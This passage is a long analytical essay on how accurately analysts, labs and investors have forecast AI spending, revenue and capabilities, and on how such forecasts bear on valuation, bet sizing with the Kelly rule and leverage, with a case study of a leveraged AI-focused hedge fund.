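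An average forecast can move too little in response to news even when every forecaster overreacts. Suppose two analysts each learn that a different customer will buy $10 billion more chips, and each overreacts by raising the sales forecast by $14 billion. The average forecast also rises by $14 billion, which is too little because sales will rise by $20 billion and each analyst knew only half of the news. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern for most of the economic variables it covers, with b positive for the average forecast but negative for individual forecasters. A consensus estimate for an AI company could therefore lag behind events even if the analysts behind it overreact.

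The SemiAnalysis forecasts show how the test would work for AI. The firm lowered its forecast of 2027 spending by $143 billion, from $770 billion to $627 billion. If actual spending is $570 billion, the revision was too small and the ratio of error to revision is +0.4. If it is $700 billion, the revision was too large and the ratio is −0.5. But this would be only one observation. Adding other firms' forecasts would not help much, because an unexpected boom or slump in AI would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. Researchers would need several years of revisions covering both good and bad times.

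### Too little for next year, too much for the next decade

Studies of ordinary companies suggest that whether investors revise their views enough depends on how far ahead they look. Forecasts of profits over the next year or two tend to change too little, as Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2019) found for stock analysts in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*. In *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, Bernard and Thomas (1989) found that shares kept rising for about 60 trading days after unexpectedly good results and kept falling after bad ones, which implies that investors' first reaction was also too weak.

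Forecasts of long-term growth tend to move too much. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) sorted American companies each year by analysts' forecasts of their long-term profit growth. The 10% of companies with the highest forecasts returned about 3% over the following year, compared with about 15% for the 10% with the lowest. The companies with the highest forecasts had grown quickly before analysts became so optimistic, but their growth then slowed and analysts lowered their forecasts.

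The study's explanation is that analysts exaggerate a real pattern. Fast-growing companies are more likely than others to become giants, but few of them do. Suppose one in 100 ordinary companies becomes a giant worth $100 billion, compared with five in 100 fast growers, and the rest are worth $5 billion. A fast grower is then worth $9.75 billion on average. An analyst struck by how much more common giants are among fast growers may act as if the chance were 15% and value the company at $19.25 billion, about twice what it is worth. An investor who pays for every new AI lab as if it were the next OpenAI may be making this mistake.

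Investors also form expectations from recent prices. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six surveys that asked investors about future share returns, with data from between 1963 and 2011. Investors expected high returns after shares had risen and low returns after they had fallen, which is called extrapolation. But returns tended to be lower when investors were most optimistic. Investors also acted on their expectations, putting more money into share funds when they expected high returns.

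Extrapolation could explain why so many fund managers cut their technology holdings in the week after chip shares collapsed. Bank of America interprets its own survey similarly, noting that the best times to buy technology shares came when managers held less than their benchmarks, and that in November they still held more than their benchmarks. But managers also had new information about politics and spending that month, so cutting their holdings was not necessarily a mistake.

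Applied to AI, this research suggests that analysts may be slow to revise their forecasts of next year's revenue and too quick to revise their forecasts for 2035. These errors would partly offset each other in a share price. For a company like Anthropic, whose value depends almost entirely on distant profits, the long-term error would matter much more.

### What later prices can and can't reveal

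If a price overreacts to news, it should later move back. Nvidia's recovery after DeepSeek and the Nasdaq's record after the September warnings both fit this pattern. The chip index also regained most of its November loss before it fell again in December.

These recoveries are weaker evidence of overreaction than they seem, because later prices also reflect later news. Nvidia recovered partly because the hyperscalers announced larger spending plans, which investors could not have known about when they sold. Chip shares are also so volatile that a rebound may be due to chance. If their annual returns have a standard deviation of 45%, the figure for monthly returns is about 13%, so they would often rise by 10% within a month of a crash even if investors had not overreacted.

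Studying only famous sell-offs also overstates how often investors overreact. It misses shocks that investors largely ignored and that proved serious only gradually, because these never caused a sharp one-day fall in prices. A fair test would list all important AI news in advance, including news that hardly moved prices, and then measure what happened over the following months.

### Why private valuations move late

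Venture investors may change their minds as quickly as anyone else, but prices take longer to reflect it. A company with $600 million in the bank that spends $25 million a month can go two years without raising another round. If comparable listed shares fall by 30% in the meantime, its official valuation does not change. Accounting rules require venture funds to estimate the current value of their holdings, but without a market price, fund managers often rely heavily on the price set in the last round.

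A company that needs money soon has less choice about accepting a lower valuation. OpenAI was raising money in October 2026 and settled for a lower valuation than it had wanted. A lab with two years of cash could have kept its old valuation and waited for investors to become more optimistic.

Postponed funding rounds also distort average valuations. In a slump, three of ten start-ups might become 20% more valuable and raise money, while the other seven lose 40% of their value and postpone their rounds. Each new valuation would then be 20% higher than that company's previous one, although the ten companies had lost 22% of their value on average. Reported valuations can therefore keep rising after investors have become more pessimistic, and a fall in the number of deals is often an earlier sign of that pessimism than a fall in prices.

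Even companies that do raise money can hide a fall in their value through special terms. Suppose a start-up's last round valued it at $10 billion, and it now needs $1 billion. An investor sees a 30% chance that the company will sell for $12 billion, a 20% chance that it will sell for $3 billion, and a 50% chance that it will be worth nothing. For simplicity, no other shareholder has special rights, and the investor is content to get the $1 billion back on average.

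| Terms of the new shares | Share of the company needed | Headline valuation |
|---|---|---|
| The right to get $1 billion back first | 22% | $4.5 billion |
| The right to get $2 billion back first | 10% | $10 billion |

Under the first terms, the investor gets about 22% of the $12 billion, or $2.67 billion, if all goes well, and gets the original $1 billion back in the cheaper sale. Under the second, the investor gets $2 billion in either case. Both deals are worth $1 billion on average under the same pessimistic forecast. But the second lets the company announce a round at an unchanged valuation of $10 billion, even though the company's expected value is only $4.2 billion.

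Founders and employees pay for the flattering headline valuation out of their share of a sale. If the company sells for $3 billion, the investor with the stronger terms takes $2 billion. Outsiders may not learn until the sale that this investor was pessimistic.

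## How accurate have forecasts of AI's growth been?

Forecasts for 2036 cannot be checked yet, but forecasts of test results, sales and spending for dates that have passed can be. Forecasters try to predict what AI systems can do, how much revenue they bring in, how much companies spend on them, and what investors earn. Someone can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Thoelcke reports that Oracle's cloud infrastructure sales rose by 121% in a year, so anyone who predicted that they would double was right. But Oracle's shares lost 34.4% between the start of 2026 and 12 November.

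### Analysts kept expecting spending to slow down

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus estimate implied that hyperscalers would raise their capital expenditure by about 20% that year. Spending grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In December 2025 analysts expected $527 billion for 2026, a rise of about 27%, and Goldman Sachs warned that this might be as much as $200 billion too low. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the 2026 figure at $777 billion, a rise of 87% and $250 billion more than analysts expected in December.

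Analysts seem to have waited for the companies to announce their plans. According to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, they raised their 2026 estimate by $127 billion, to $667 billion, once the companies began to report fourth-quarter results. But the companies' own plans were also too low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at a little over $640 billion in January and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. The real increase was probably larger, because Microsoft had meanwhile stopped counting some of its leases as capital expenditure.

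Forecasts made further in advance had larger errors. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) found that by August 2026, analysts had raised their first estimates of five companies' spending in the 2027 fiscal year by an average of 183%. Their estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The average revision over the past decade was an increase of 33%, so early estimates tended to be too low even before the boom.

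Analysts still expect growth to stop soon. In Vanguard's chart, the consensus forecast for the hyperscalers' spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Earlier forecasts of a slowdown were wrong, but that doesn't show this one is, because growth will eventually slow. Some investors expect even less spending. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said in November that data-centre spending through 2030 might total $3 trillion or $4 trillion, down from her firm's projection of $7 trillion. The consensus for the hyperscalers alone adds up to about $4.6 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

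### Nvidia outsold its own forecasts

Nvidia's executives can see their customers' orders, yet their revenue forecasts have also been too low. From the quarter that ended in April 2023 until mid-2024, revenue beat the midpoint of the company's forecast range by 13% on average, more than twice the usual margin over the previous decade, according to Fortune (2024). The gap has since narrowed. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia forecast $108 billion and reported $115.8 billion, 7% more. Listed companies like to beat their forecasts, so some of the gap is probably deliberate.

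Analysts made larger errors a year ahead. In January 2024 they expected Nvidia's data-centre revenue to be $22.2 billion in the quarter that ended a year later. S&P Global (2025) reports that they had raised this to $34.0 billion by the end of the quarter, and Nvidia then reported $35.6 billion. Their errors have since become smaller. Early in 2026, at the start of Nvidia's 2027 fiscal year, analysts expected revenue of $367.7 billion for the year, according to Sharma in *Investor Outlook*. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a forecast of about $130 billion for the final quarter, which, added to Nvidia's results so far, would bring the year's revenue to more than $400 billion.

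A forecast from the start of the boom missed by far more. In June 2023, Morningstar's *Nvidia Upgraded But Shares Now Overvalued* (Colello, 2023) predicted that Nvidia's revenue would grow by 23% a year until fiscal 2028, which would take it from $27 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $76 billion. Nvidia's revenue reached $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, nearly three times as much and two years sooner. The forecast was already optimistic by ordinary standards, since few companies of that size grow by 23% a year for five years.

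Nvidia's next big test is whether it can meet its own forecast. In August 2026 the company predicted growth a full year ahead for the first time (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). It forecast 70% growth, which implies revenue of about $700 billion in fiscal 2028, while analysts had expected $570 billion. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, said demand was growing even faster and the forecast reflected what suppliers could deliver.

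### What the labs and the sceptics predicted

The AI labs' own forecasts have a mixed record. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion that year, and its revenue was about $13 billion. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic expected annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion, 2.6 times its most optimistic figure, even though a company that raises money on its forecasts has a reason to exaggerate them.

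The best-known sceptical forecasts appeared in *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, which Goldman Sachs published in June 2024. Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve, and thought investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses did not appear within 12 to 18 months. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only 0.9% to American GDP over ten years. The same report included a more optimistic forecast of 6.1% from Goldman economist Joseph Briggs.

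Covello's doubts about demand look wrong so far, since businesses now pay tens of billions of dollars a year for AI. He also doubted that investment in AI would earn a good return, and that question is still open, as is the similar one behind Sequoia's $600 billion calculation. Acemoglu's and Briggs's forecasts run to 2034, so nobody can score them yet.

Investors were nervous about overspending in July 2024, when Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech's AI Splurge Worries Investors* (2024) reported that hyperscalers had spent about $357 billion on capital expenditure and research in a year. Four of them spent more than $515 billion on capital expenditure alone in the first nine months of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count.

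| Subject | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of hyperscaler capital expenditure in 2024 | Start of 2024 | About 20% | More than 50% |
| The same in 2025 | Start of 2025 | About 20% | More than 50% |
| Hyperscaler capital expenditure in 2026 | December 2025 | $527 billion | About $777 billion, partly estimated |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, quarter to January 2025 | January 2024 | $22.2 billion | $35.6 billion |
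| Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2027 | Early 2026 | $367.7 billion | On course for more than $400 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028 | June 2023 | About $76 billion | $215.9 billion by fiscal 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | March 2025 | $12.7 billion | About $13 billion |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | October 2025 | $20–26 billion | $68 billion in the third quarter |
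| AI's effect on American GDP over ten years | June 2024 | 0.9% (Acemoglu) or 6.1% (Briggs) | Unknown until 2034 |

### Forecasting the spending did not guarantee a profit

An investor who correctly forecast the hyperscalers' spending in 2026 could still have lost money by buying their shares. Barron's calculated in August that shares in the five largest spenders had fallen by an average of 3.6% since January, while shares in five of their suppliers had risen by an average of 100%. The suppliers came from a recent list by the research firm Evercore ISI, so the selection may have benefited from hindsight. CoreWeave was on that list, and by 12 November its shares were down 23.4% for the year, although its latest quarterly revenue had risen by 168% and beaten analysts' consensus forecast.

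Share prices can also rise much faster than profit forecasts. By mid-December 2025, the average share in a group of AI infrastructure companies that Goldman Sachs tracks had returned 44% for the year, while analysts had raised their forecasts of these companies' profits by only 9%. Most of the gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit, which they could not have predicted from even a perfect profit forecast.

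Nvidia's critics made the opposite mistake. Colello thought a share was worth $300 when it cost nearly $400. Damodaran also put very low odds on a value of $400 or more, according to The Irish Times (2023), but sold only half his shares. At $400 a share, the company was worth about $1 trillion, and by August 2026 it was worth more than $5 trillion. That rise does not prove Damodaran's odds wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but Nvidia's revenue did grow eightfold in three years.

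### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd made the broadest recent attempt to compare forecasters. He reviewed forecasts made over about 18 months, including his own, and ranked groups by how far off they were.

- Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public.
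- AI experts did better but were still too slow.
- Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done well.

The next table shows some of the forecasts behind this ranking. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes 80% of the time. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario of very rapid progress.

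| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| First solution of a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
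| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Forecasters were much less wrong about revenue than about mathematics. Most were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. An investor who relied on the superforecasters would therefore have been badly surprised by AI's capabilities, but less surprised by its revenue.

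Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Investors can make the same mistake with a company whose sales double every year from a small base.

### How far to trust the scores

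Todd published his results in October, before many of the forecasts came due. This timing favours the conclusion that people predicted too little, because a forecast of $90 billion by December is proved too low as soon as revenue clearly passes $90 billion, while a forecast can't be proved too high until the year ends. Todd concedes that his own forecast of $225 billion might turn out to be too high.

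How accurate forecasts appear also depends on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest public predictions" about AI, and by August only one of the five with a final result had come true. That was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failed predictions included Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and another that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Someone who reads only the Ledger would conclude that people expect too much of AI.

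Some of the apparent contradiction between the two records comes from how they treat late forecasts. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd considers it a useful guide from a forecaster who is usually a little early. For an investor, a year's delay may be harmless, or it may bankrupt a company that has borrowed to buy chips.

### Was OpenAI's revenue $70 billion or $50 billion?

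Scoring a revenue forecast requires knowing how the company counts revenue. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached almost $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that it was $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* also reported that the company had given investors the lower figure.

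OpenAI had not lost any sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the sale gross, recording the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts some partner sales net, recording only its own share. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the same way as Anthropic's, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on factors such as who controls the relationship with the customer.

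Suppose a lab sells $45 billion a year directly and another $25 billion through partners that keep 80%:

Gross: 45 + 25 = $70 billion
Net: 45 + 0.20 × 25 = $50 billion

The lab has $50 billion left after paying its partners, and earns the same profit, whether it counts revenue gross or net, but its valuation as a multiple of revenue changes. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI was worth 18 times its gross revenue and 25 times its net revenue. Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion was 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, counted gross. OpenAI therefore looks cheaper than Anthropic if an analyst counts both companies' revenue gross, but more expensive if the analyst uses the figure each company reports.

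A change in how revenue is counted can also look like growth. Mills' first report said that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, which implies a starting point of about $41 billion. If that starting figure was gross, revenue did grow that much, but if it was net, net revenue grew only 21%, from $41 billion to $50 billion.

The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was too low on any of these measures. The companies' own figures for September add up to about $118 billion. If net counting reduced Anthropic's revenue by the same proportion as OpenAI's, the total would be about $99 billion. A forecast of $110 billion would have been too low compared with the $118 billion total but too high compared with the $99 billion total.

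Confusing annualized revenue with a year's actual revenue causes larger errors. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was on track for annualized revenue of $9 billion by the end of that year. Its actual revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. Both figures can be correct, because a fast-growing company earns much less over the year than its December sales multiplied by 12. But anyone who compared the two would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had earned only about half of what was forecast.

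### Over ten years, forecasts are usually too high

The recent underestimates contrast with decades of research on fast-growing companies. In *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, La Porta (1996) found that American shares with the highest forecasts of long-term profit growth returned about 20 percentage points less over the following year than those with the lowest. In the later study by Bordalo and colleagues, the gap was about 12 points.

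These low returns suggest that investors believed forecasts that were too high. Dechow and Sloan (1997) tested this in *Returns to Contrarian Investment Strategies* and found that investors' trust in analysts' growth forecasts explained more than half of the extra return from buying unpopular shares.

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) compared analysts' forecasts of profit growth with companies' actual growth. Analysts expected the profits of the companies they were most optimistic about to grow by more than 20% a year, but those profits grew about half as fast over the next five years. Past growth did little to predict which companies' profits would keep growing fast. The number of companies that grew faster than the typical company year after year was close to what chance would produce.

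The study also gives a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Only about one company in ten increased its profits by more than 18% a year for ten years. For Anthropic, the reverse DCF requires revenue growth of 25% a year for ten years, starting from $68 billion. Some of the most successful companies in history once had sales of about that size:

| Company | Revenue at the start | Revenue ten years later | Growth a year |
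|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $61 billion (2012) | $514 billion (2022) | 24% |
| Alphabet | $66 billion (2014) | $350 billion (2024) | 18% |
| Apple | $65 billion (2010) | $275 billion (2020) | 15% |
| Microsoft | $62 billion (2010) | $143 billion (2020) | 9% |

None of them managed 25%, and most other companies of that size grew far more slowly. Nvidia may be the first exception. It had sales of $61 billion in fiscal 2024, and growing 25% a year for ten years would take it to $567 billion. If its own forecast for fiscal 2028 is right, Nvidia will pass that figure in four years. An investor can therefore argue that AI has made the old base rates too low, but the evidence is one company that sells equipment to others in a boom whose lasting value is still in doubt.

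Forecasters can be too pessimistic about a company's next two years and too optimistic about its next ten. Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion, and analysts expect it to grow 40% a year. Revenue actually grows 100% in the first year, 80% in the second, and 15% a year after that.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after two years | $20 billion | $36 billion |
| Revenue after ten years | $289 billion | $110 billion |

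After two years the analysts look far too cautious, and many would raise long-term forecasts that were already much too high. Nearly all the AI forecasts that can be scored so far cover less than three years. They are good evidence that people underestimated how quickly the boom would grow, but weak evidence about how long it will last.

The comparison is also subject to selection bias. People check forecasts for Nvidia and Anthropic because those companies became important. In 2023 investors had high hopes for many other AI companies that have since failed or been sold cheaply, but hardly anyone checks what their founders predicted. The academic studies include every company that analysts covered, so disappointing companies count as much as successful ones.

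### Wrong nine times in ten, yet well calibrated

A forecaster who gives probabilities can earn a score that rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − result)²

A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that hyperscalers will spend more than $700 billion, and they do. That forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The analyst also gives an 80% chance that OpenAI will list its shares this year, and it doesn't, which scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 the analyst would have scored by answering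 50% to both questions.

A venture investor who backs ten start-ups and gives each a 10% chance of success should expect nine to fail, so nine failures don't show that the investor forecasts badly.

| Chance given to each start-up | Brier score after one success in ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.090 |
| 3% | 0.095 |
| 0% | 0.100 |

The Brier score heavily penalizes the investor who said 50%, but it barely separates a forecast of 10% from one of 3%. For a venture fund, that difference can matter more than any other. In the earlier example of a company that might reach $50 billion, a 10% chance of success tripled the fund's money on average, while a 3% chance produced an average loss. A fund therefore needs to compare its stated odds with its profits as well as check its Brier score.

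An investor who can tell good start-ups from bad ones can score better. Suppose 10 of 100 start-ups succeed. One investor gives each of them a 10% chance and scores 0.090. Another gives a 40% chance to 20 start-ups, of which eight succeed, and a 2.5% chance to the other 80, of which two succeed. Both investors are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores a better 0.068 and knows which 20 to back, although 12 of those 20 fail.

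### Many forecasts, few independent tests

Scores like these are reliable only with many independent results, but the results of AI forecasts mostly depend on one shared cause. Suppose analysts predict capital expenditure at five companies for each of three years, and all 15 forecasts are too low. If the forecasts were unbiased and their errors independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 32,768, which would be strong evidence that analysts are biased. But if one surprise a year affects all five companies, there are only three independent results, and the chance is 1 in 8. If a single surprise about demand for AI explains all three years, the chance is 1 in 2. Including forecasts for Nvidia, CoreWeave and Anthropic would therefore add little evidence. The revision test has the same weakness.

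Accounts of past forecasts also come mostly from investors who succeeded. If 1,000 investors each guess three coin tosses, about 125 will get all three right by chance. Venture capitalists with a similar run of correct guesses raise new funds and give interviews about how they recognised AI's potential early. Partners whose funds did badly often can't raise another, and their forecasts are forgotten when the firm closes.

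Most investors never state a probability. A fund manager who says that AI "could" disappoint cannot be proved wrong, and an analyst who publishes a single revenue figure does not say how far off it might be. The spread between analysts' estimates is a poor substitute because it measures only how much they disagree. Just before Nvidia reported its results for the quarter to January 2025, S&P Global's estimates of its data-centre sales ranged from $31.8 billion to $38.1 billion. Even when analysts agree, they can all be wrong, as many were a year earlier.

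Todd gave ranges for his forecasts, and three of the five results fell inside them. If he had meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, he should have expected four. But if the results were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time.

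## How should capital be allocated when forecasts are this uncertain?

Investors who can't tell a 10% chance of success from a 3% one still have to decide how much money to put into AI. Several methods turn uncertain forecasts into an amount to invest, but for AI shares the amounts differ widely, mainly because the methods treat rare, extreme outcomes differently.

### When one scenario decides the average

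In scenario weighting, an investor lists possible futures, estimates how likely each one is and what the investment would be worth in it, and compares the probability-weighted average value with the price. CFA Institute recommends this method, with explicit probabilities, for valuing companies that use AI.

| Scenario | Chance | Value of the stake | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
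| Failure | 55% | $20 | $11.00 |
| Steady growth | 35% | $110 | $38.50 |
| Boom | 9% | $300 | $27.00 |
| Transformation | 1% | $5,000 | $50.00 |
| Average | | | $126.50 |

The stake loses most of its value more than half the time, and it looks cheap only because of the last scenario, transformation. The first three scenarios contribute just $76.50 to the average, so the decision depends on how likely transformation is. If the chance is 0.3%, and failure is correspondingly likelier, the average is $92. If it is 2%, the average is $176. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities, and more careful work on the other scenarios would hardly help.

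Wachter and Wachter simulate the American economy to 2050, with similarly skewed results. In their most moderate scenario, AI has added about 5% to GDP by 2030, and further booms may follow. Most commonly, in 44% of simulations, no further boom arrives and the gain stays near 5%. The average gain is about 30%, partly because a few simulations contain five or more booms.

CFA Institute also advises cautious assumptions about the distant future. An analyst who values the stake at no more than $500 in any scenario gets an average of $81.50, which barely changes with the chance of transformation. The cap makes the estimate more stable only because the analyst has decided in advance that the extreme scenario hardly matters. Such a cap would also rule out many venture investments.

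As in the bond market, an extra dollar matters less in futures where people are rich, which the average also leaves out. If transformation makes everyone 20 times richer, the $5,000 could count as $250, which would lower the average to $79. But the money would matter more than it does today to an investor who loses their job to AI, so two people with identical forecasts can sensibly disagree about whether to buy.

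### How much to stake

Even a good bet can ruin someone who stakes too much on it. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many repeated bets:

f = p − (1 − p) / b

Here f is the fraction of wealth to stake, p is the chance of winning, and b is the profit per dollar staked. Take a bet that pays 20 to 1, so a winner gains $20 for each dollar and a loser loses the dollar:

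Believed chance of 10%: 0.10 − 0.90 / 20 = 5.5% of wealth
True chance of 5%: 0.05 − 0.95 / 20 = 0.25% of wealth

Halving the probability from 10% to 5% cuts the right stake by a factor of 22, because 5% is barely above the 4.8% needed to break even. The next table shows what $100 becomes after 100 such bets if the investor wins exactly as often as the true probability implies.

| Fraction of wealth staked each time | True chance is 10% | True chance is 5% |
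|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $1,026 | $19 |
| 2.75% | $651 | $63 |
| 0.25% | $130 | $101 |

An investor who stakes 5.5% because they think the chance of success is 10% loses four-fifths of their money if the chance is really 5%. The bet still has a positive expected value at 5%, so average wealth across many such investors would rise to about $132, but a few lucky ones would hold most of it.

The middle row shows why many users of the rule stake only half of what it recommends. They give up about a fifth of the growth rate if their estimate is right, but lose much less than they would with the full stake if it is too high.

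This form of the rule assumes that bets are independent and made one after another, but AI investments often aren't. Someone who puts 5.5% of their wealth into each of ten AI start-ups at once may in effect have made a single bet of 55%, ten times what the rule allows. Staged funding reduces this danger by keeping the first payments small.

### A fund built on a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund shows how much the size of a bet can matter even when the forecast behind it is largely right. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027. He then launched a fund of the same name. According to Fortune (2026), it concentrated on listed companies, and its seed backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund's thesis was that increasingly capable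 AI would require huge amounts of chips, memory, data centres and power.

The fund did well at first. It returned 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, compared with 6% for the S&P 500, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. By June 2026 it had gained more than 1,000% since its launch, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*.

In July 2026, AI shares fell and the fund nearly collapsed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own capital. Some of its main holdings fell by 30%, and rival traders who had worked out what it owned sold those shares short. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund's own sales pushed prices down further. It finally sold most of its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel at more than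 10% below the market price. Its assets had shrunk from $45 billion to about $10 billion.

The returns it reported are consistent with each other, and show what happened to $100 invested at the start of 2026:

| Date | Reported return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | +439% for the half-year | $539 |
| End of July | −67% for the month | $178 |
| End of September | −65% for the quarter | $189 |

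The half-year figure comes from The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, and the quarterly one from Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

### Right about AI, ruined by borrowing

Borrowing can turn a temporary fall in prices into a permanent loss. Suppose a fund has $1 of capital, borrows $3 and buys $4 of shares. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $3.60 and the capital has shrunk to $0.60. Its shares are now worth six times its capital. If its lenders insist on the original ratio of four, it has to sell $1.20 of shares, a third of what it owns. When prices return to where they started, the fund has only $0.87 of capital. A fall of 25% would have wiped out its capital. The Decoder points out that Aschenbrenner's forced sales came just before some of the shares rebounded.

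A version of the Kelly rule for traded shares gives a sense of how confident an investor would have to be to borrow this much. It sets the ratio of holdings to capital by taking the expected yearly return, subtracting the cost of borrowing, and dividing by the variance (the standard deviation squared). For chip shares with a standard deviation of 45%, the rule supports holding four times one's capital only if the expected return exceeds the cost of borrowing by 81 percentage points a year. If the excess were 40 points, which would still be extraordinary, the rule would support holding about twice one's capital, and a fund that kept to four times would typically not grow at all in the long run.

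Semafor compared the episode with the 2021 collapse of Archegos, another investment firm that borrowed heavily to buy a few stocks. Archegos left its lenders with large losses, whereas Aschenbrenner used Citadel's money to repay his lenders.

### What the fund's filings and returns can prove

Large American investment managers must disclose certain holdings every quarter. At the end of March 2026, the fund reported $3.9 billion of shares and $8.5 billion of put options, which gain value when prices fall, according to the data site Arkolith. By the end of June, it reported $20.2 billion in holdings, with 56% in the memory-chip makers Sandisk and Micron, according to SentiSense's *Situational Awareness*.

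Such filings are easy to misread. They list options at the value of the underlying shares rather than what the fund paid, so $8.5 billion of puts may have cost a small fraction of that. They leave out short sales, borrowing and private stakes, such as the fund's holding in Anthropic. They usually appear about 45 days after the quarter ends, so most outsiders could not see the June holdings until after the fund had sold them.

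The September filing has a similar gap. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund had resumed trading and owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian cloud company whose shares fell by 58% in October. The filing does not show whether the fund still owned the shares when they fell, and the returns only run through September.

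A fund's return can be accurately reported and still differ greatly from what its investors earned. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that the fund was up about 80% for the year at the end of July, but that the trading firm Jane Street had made nothing on its stake in 2026. They do not explain the difference, but the timing of payments into the fund could account for it. An investor who put in $100 in January and another $116 at the end of June would have had $216 at the end of July, the same amount they had paid in.

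In October 2025, some people saw Aschenbrenner as a rare genius, while others, including former OpenAI colleagues, saw him as a lucky novice (Fortune, 2025). His fund's returns since then can't settle which view is right. His essay correctly predicted that companies would build far more data centres, and the fund made large gains by investing on that forecast. But anyone who borrowed to buy memory shares in early 2026 would also have made a lot of money, whatever they believed about AI. To separate insight from leverage, a researcher would have to compare the fund's monthly returns with those of a chip index bought with the same amount of borrowed money. The fund's gains also can't confirm the forecast of human-level AI, because a memory shortage raises prices whether or not such systems arrive.

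### Rules that need no probabilities

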